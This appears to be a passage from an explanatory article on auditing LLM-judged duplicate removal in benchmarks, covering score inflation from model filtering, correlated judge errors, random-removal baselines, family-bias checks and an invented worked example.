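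Rankings barely changed, with at most 2 of the 45 pairs of models swapping places, and the formula explains why. In French, nine of the ten models gained between 5.7 and 7.0 points, so their leads over one another changed by at most 1.3 points. (The tenth, DeepSeek-7B, scored at chance level and gained 2.0.) The largest of these changes was in Llama-3.1-8B's lead over GLM-4-9B, which fell from 1.8 points to 0.5. By the formula, Llama must have led by about 6 points on the removed pairs. If its overall lead had been 1 point, a similar drop would have reversed the order.

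Tang and Qu used people as a control to test whether any disagreement with a label marks a hard item, whoever disagrees. Sound pairs flagged by one person were 13.7 points harder for the tested models, and those flagged by a majority of three people were 21.7 points harder. All seven model validators flagged harder pairs than one person did, by 5.2 to 18.5 points. The choosing validators and their panel flagged about as many pairs as the majority of three people did, and those pairs were 5.8 to 10.5 points harder than the majority's. The main filter's flagged pairs were only about as hard as the majority's, but it flagged over three times as many, so its effect on scores comes largely from how many pairs it removed.

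Tang and Qu then repeated the test on 756 Dutch sentence pairs, fixing the prompts, the main filter and the criteria for success before they saw any output. The effect replicated, with flagged sound pairs 13.4 points harder and filtering raising scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did. The comparison with human flagging gave weaker results. Only one of the seven validators flagged significantly harder pairs than a single person did, and filtering by model gave the same average score as filtering by people.

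### How much of this applies to duplicates

A validator that picks the wrong sentence has failed the test item itself. Removing the pairs it flags therefore removes items that a strong language model gets wrong, so it makes sense that other models get them wrong too. A judge of duplicates flags two items because it sees no difference that matters between them, without answering either. Its mistakes raise scores only if models tend to fail the item that gets deleted. This could happen with the two Monty Hall puzzles, since a model that misses the difference fails one of them. But for most wrong flags, there is no obvious reason for the deleted item to be the harder one.

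In a variant of the experiment closer to a judge's work, Tang and Qu showed the validators the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. The sound pairs flagged this way were still 14.2 to 18.9 points harder, so the effect doesn't depend on hiding the label from the validators. I'd guess the effect is smaller for duplicates, but nobody has checked.

The experiment also wasn't designed to test whether a validator helps models from its own developer. Only one tested model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, shares a developer with a validator. After the Gemini filter, it gained 6.0 points in French, slightly less than the 6.4-point average for the other eight models that scored above chance. This result shows no sign of favouritism, but one model is too little evidence to settle the question.

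Better evidence on related models comes from benchmarks whose developers used models' answers to choose the items. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps only tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve, among other criteria. Li simulated such panels from stored results. With eight models on the panel, counting a model's own results lowered its score by about 4.1 points, because tasks it failed were more likely to be kept and tasks it solved were more likely to be removed. With 96 models, the drop was 0.4 points.

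The panel's choices also lowered the scores of related models that had no vote. When four of the eight panel members came from one model line, other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more mixed panel, relative to similar models from other lines (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) had warned that filtering with one model can make a test unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained base. Keeping the questions that a model line fails lowers that line's scores, so a rule that deleted those questions would raise them. A judge that reads only the questions doesn't use models' results, but the problem returns if someone uses tested models' results to decide which duplicate to keep.

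### Why adding judges helps less than expected

One precaution is to have several judges vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this in grading. It had three small models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) vote on whether answers were correct, and compared them with GPT-4 judging alone. On three sets of factual questions, the jury's kappa with human graders was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, against 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4, at less than a seventh of the cost. The jury's errors also varied less from one tested model to another. Part of its advantage came from GPT-4's poor prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its lowest kappa from 0.63 to 0.73.

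Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far that holds, using a task that resembles comparing two questions: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

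$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The design effect applies to judges as well as to duplicate questions. Nine judges from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The test was built to include many items on which people disagree, so the error rates are high, but the correlation was similar on other tasks.

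Taking only one judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9, partly because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found shared errors among newer models from different families. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok judge each picked the better of two answers over 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 effective votes. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

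For duplicates, the difference can be large. In the earlier example of 10,000 candidate pairs, requiring two independent yeses raised precision from 0.49 to 0.94. If the two verdicts come from judges with an error correlation of 0.56, they share about 276 wrong flags instead of 24, and precision reaches only 0.61. (The correlation comes from comparing answers and may be different for duplicates.)

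In Tang and Qu's experiment, the panel arguably made things worse. It found fewer of the faulty English pairs than Claude or GPT alone, and the sound pairs it flagged were 32.1 points harder for the tested models, the largest gap of all seven validators. The intervals overlap, so this may be chance, but majority voting could explain it. A majority vote drops mistakes that only one model makes and keeps those that at least two share, which the tested models are likely to make too.

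A panel still helps when the worry is one model family's influence. If only the GPT judge tends to delete questions that GPT models fail, two other judges can outvote it. A panel doesn't correct mistakes that its judges share, and those tend to raise every model's scores. In Kohli's data, verdicts with at least one dissenter were right only 63% of the time, compared with 91% for unanimous ones, so split votes are a good place for human reviewers to start.

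### What to compare the result with

Any deletion changes scores a little, so the change after the judge's deletions has to be compared with what random deletions do. For a random removal, $g$ equals $G$ on average, and the change in the lead has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{u f}{(1-f)\,N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $u$ is the share of items that exactly one of the two models passes. With 1,000 items, $u$ = 30% and $f$ = 10%, this is 0.58 points. About 95% of random removals would change A's lead by no more than 1.1 points in either direction. The change in the opening example is therefore right at the edge of what chance produces.

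In practice it is easier to draw 1,000 random sets of the same size and recompute the scores each time. The random sets should have the same topic mix as the deleted items. If most deletions are in algebra and A is weak in algebra, A's lead will grow no matter which algebra questions are deleted.

A check for inflated scores works better if the random removals match the judge's only in size and topic. Matching difficulty too would hide the effect that Tang and Qu found, because removing equally hard random items would also have raised scores. Matching difficulty does help when checking whether the judge favoured one model over another, as long as the difficulty estimates come from models outside the comparison.

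The choice of comparison subset matters a great deal. Li studied the MMLU questions that survived into MMLU-Pro. The developers of MMLU-Pro had dropped questions that most of eight models answered correctly. Among 1,191 pairs of models unconnected to those eight, 113 changed order on the surviving questions. Random subsets matched on subject produced 6 to 19 changes. Matching on difficulty as well raised this to 28 to 48, and adding the letter of the correct answer raised it to 46 to 63. Most of the remaining gap came from models that scored close to chance.

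Close competitors can also swap places while the overall ranking stays stable. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) kept the half of each benchmark on which model families differed least after accounting for ability. The full ranking hardly changed. But on four of five benchmarks, 31–47% of the cross-family pairs that had been within one point of each other swapped places, compared with 11–25% for random halves matched on topic and difficulty. They deliberately selected items by family differences, so removing questions that a judge marks as duplicates should cause much less reordering. Still, results for models within a point of each other are worth reporting separately.

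To isolate the influence of a judge's family, one can repeat the removal without that family's judge. However, leaving out a judge can also change the scores of unrelated models, as *DistressBench* (2026) illustrates for grading. Three judges decided by majority whether answers from 25 models met each of a list of criteria. With one judge gone, both remaining judges had to agree that a criterion was met, so every model's score fell. The leading model, Muse Spark 1.2, is made by Meta, as was the most lenient judge. Without that judge, its score fell by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, but models with no family on the panel fell by 0.076, so the drop doesn't show that the judge favored Meta's model.

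The baseline for each judge has to be the score change that removing that same judge causes in unaffiliated models, meaning those from families without a judge. Removing the Gemini judge lowered these models' scores by only 0.023, and using an average over all three judges as the baseline would have made Meta's judge look biased. In duplicate removal, the stricter vote leads to fewer deletions, and the unaffiliated models again supply the baseline.

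An audit should compare scores as well as ranks. In *AlienBench* (2026), which tests how novel models' outputs are, three of four models kept their rank when the judge from their own developer was removed from the panel, and the fourth ranked higher. The paper notes that this check misses changes in score that leave the rank the same. Even a balanced panel's results still depend somewhat on which judges are in it. Awuni and colleagues found, also in grading, that dropping one of four families changed the outcome of 2.2–13.4% of comparisons.

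### The audit, step by step

1. Fix the rules before seeing any scores. They include the definition of a duplicate, the length of the shortlist, the prompt, the number of votes needed, the grouping rule and the way of choosing which version stays. Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that someone could otherwise adjust the settings afterwards to favour a particular model. Very little data can be enough when someone picks it for its effect: *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top model on popular leaderboards.
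2. Hide the tested models' answers and results from the judges. If the choice between two versions has to depend on results, for instance to keep the one that separates models better, take them from models that aren't in the comparison. Zheng and Yang did something similar by choosing items with one half of the model owners and scoring the other half.
3. Use judges from several families, none with enough votes to decide alone, and save every verdict.
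4. Repeat the removal with each family's judge left out. The saved verdicts are enough for this, so it costs no new judging. When choosing between two versions at random, draw the random numbers once and reuse them, or the versions of the benchmark will differ for reasons unrelated to the judges.
5. Compare the change in scores and leads with random removals of the same size and topic mix.
6. Have people review the flagged pairs without seeing the votes or the models' results. If there are too many, start with split votes and with pairs whose deletion moves a close comparison, but add random samples of the remaining flagged pairs and of the unflagged ones.
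7. Publish the removed items, the judges' names and votes, and the scores of every model before and after. Li also recommends keeping the results item by item, so that others can recompute the comparison.

Publishing scores from before and after removal can reveal changes that ranks alone would miss. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images, cut 23,250 items to 7,262, for reasons other than duplication, and published scores for 27 models on both versions. The ranks correlated at 0.98 and the top three models kept their places, but the average score fell by 20.3 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the runner-up grew from 2.9 to 5.1.

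The same audit works when near-duplicates share their weight instead of being deleted. The comparison is then between the weighted and unweighted scores.

### An example with invented scores

In this invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 items. The model families Alpha, Beta and Gamma each supply one judge and one tested model, and Delta supplies only a tested model. If at least two judges flag a pair of items as redundant, a random number drawn in advance decides which of the two to delete. No item is in more than one flagged pair. This process deletes 100 items, of which Alpha's model had passed 66 and Beta's 74.

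| Version | Items | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Delta | Alpha's lead over Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 1,000 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 65.0 | 2.0 |
| All three judges | 900 | 72.7 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 65.0 | 3.1 |
| Without Alpha's judge | 930 | 72.0 | 69.7 | 68.0 | 65.1 | 2.4 |
| Without Beta's judge | 932 | 72.3 | 69.7 | 68.0 | 65.0 | 2.6 |
| Without Gamma's judge | 934 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 64.9 | 2.6 |
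| After human review | 916 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 67.8 | 64.7 | 2.2 |

Alpha's lead over Beta has grown by 1.1 points. In 1,000 random removals with the same topic mix, the lead changes by at least that much about one time in twenty, which is borderline. Four models also form six pairs, so if the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one would show a change this unusual would be about one in four.

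Leaving out any one of the three judges shrinks the lead, from 3.1 points to 2.4 without Alpha's judge and to 2.6 when either of the others is left out. The two remaining judges both have to agree, and they delete about a third fewer items whichever judge is missing. Only the 0.2-point difference, or about two questions, could come from Alpha's judge favoring its own family. Delta's score hardly changes in any version, so the stricter vote hasn't made the benchmark easier or harder in general.

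Two people then review all 100 flagged pairs and find that 16 aren't duplicates. The auditors restore the 16 items that were deleted by mistake. Alpha's model had passed 5 of them and Beta's 13, so these mistakes account for nearly all of the change in Alpha's lead. The two models had each passed 61 of the 84 items that stay deleted. Alpha's lead is now 2.2 points, and the small increase that remains is what the formula gives for $f$ = 8.4% and $g$ = 0.

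Of the 30 deletions that needed the vote of Alpha's judge, 10 were among the 16 mistakes, compared with 8 of 32 for Beta's judge and 8 of 34 for Gamma's. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. The auditors therefore report that they corrected wrong deletions that had shifted the comparison, and that they found no clear sign of a family effect. They publish the 84 deleted items, the 16 they restored and all the votes, so a reader with a stricter definition of a duplicate can put more items back and recompute the scores.
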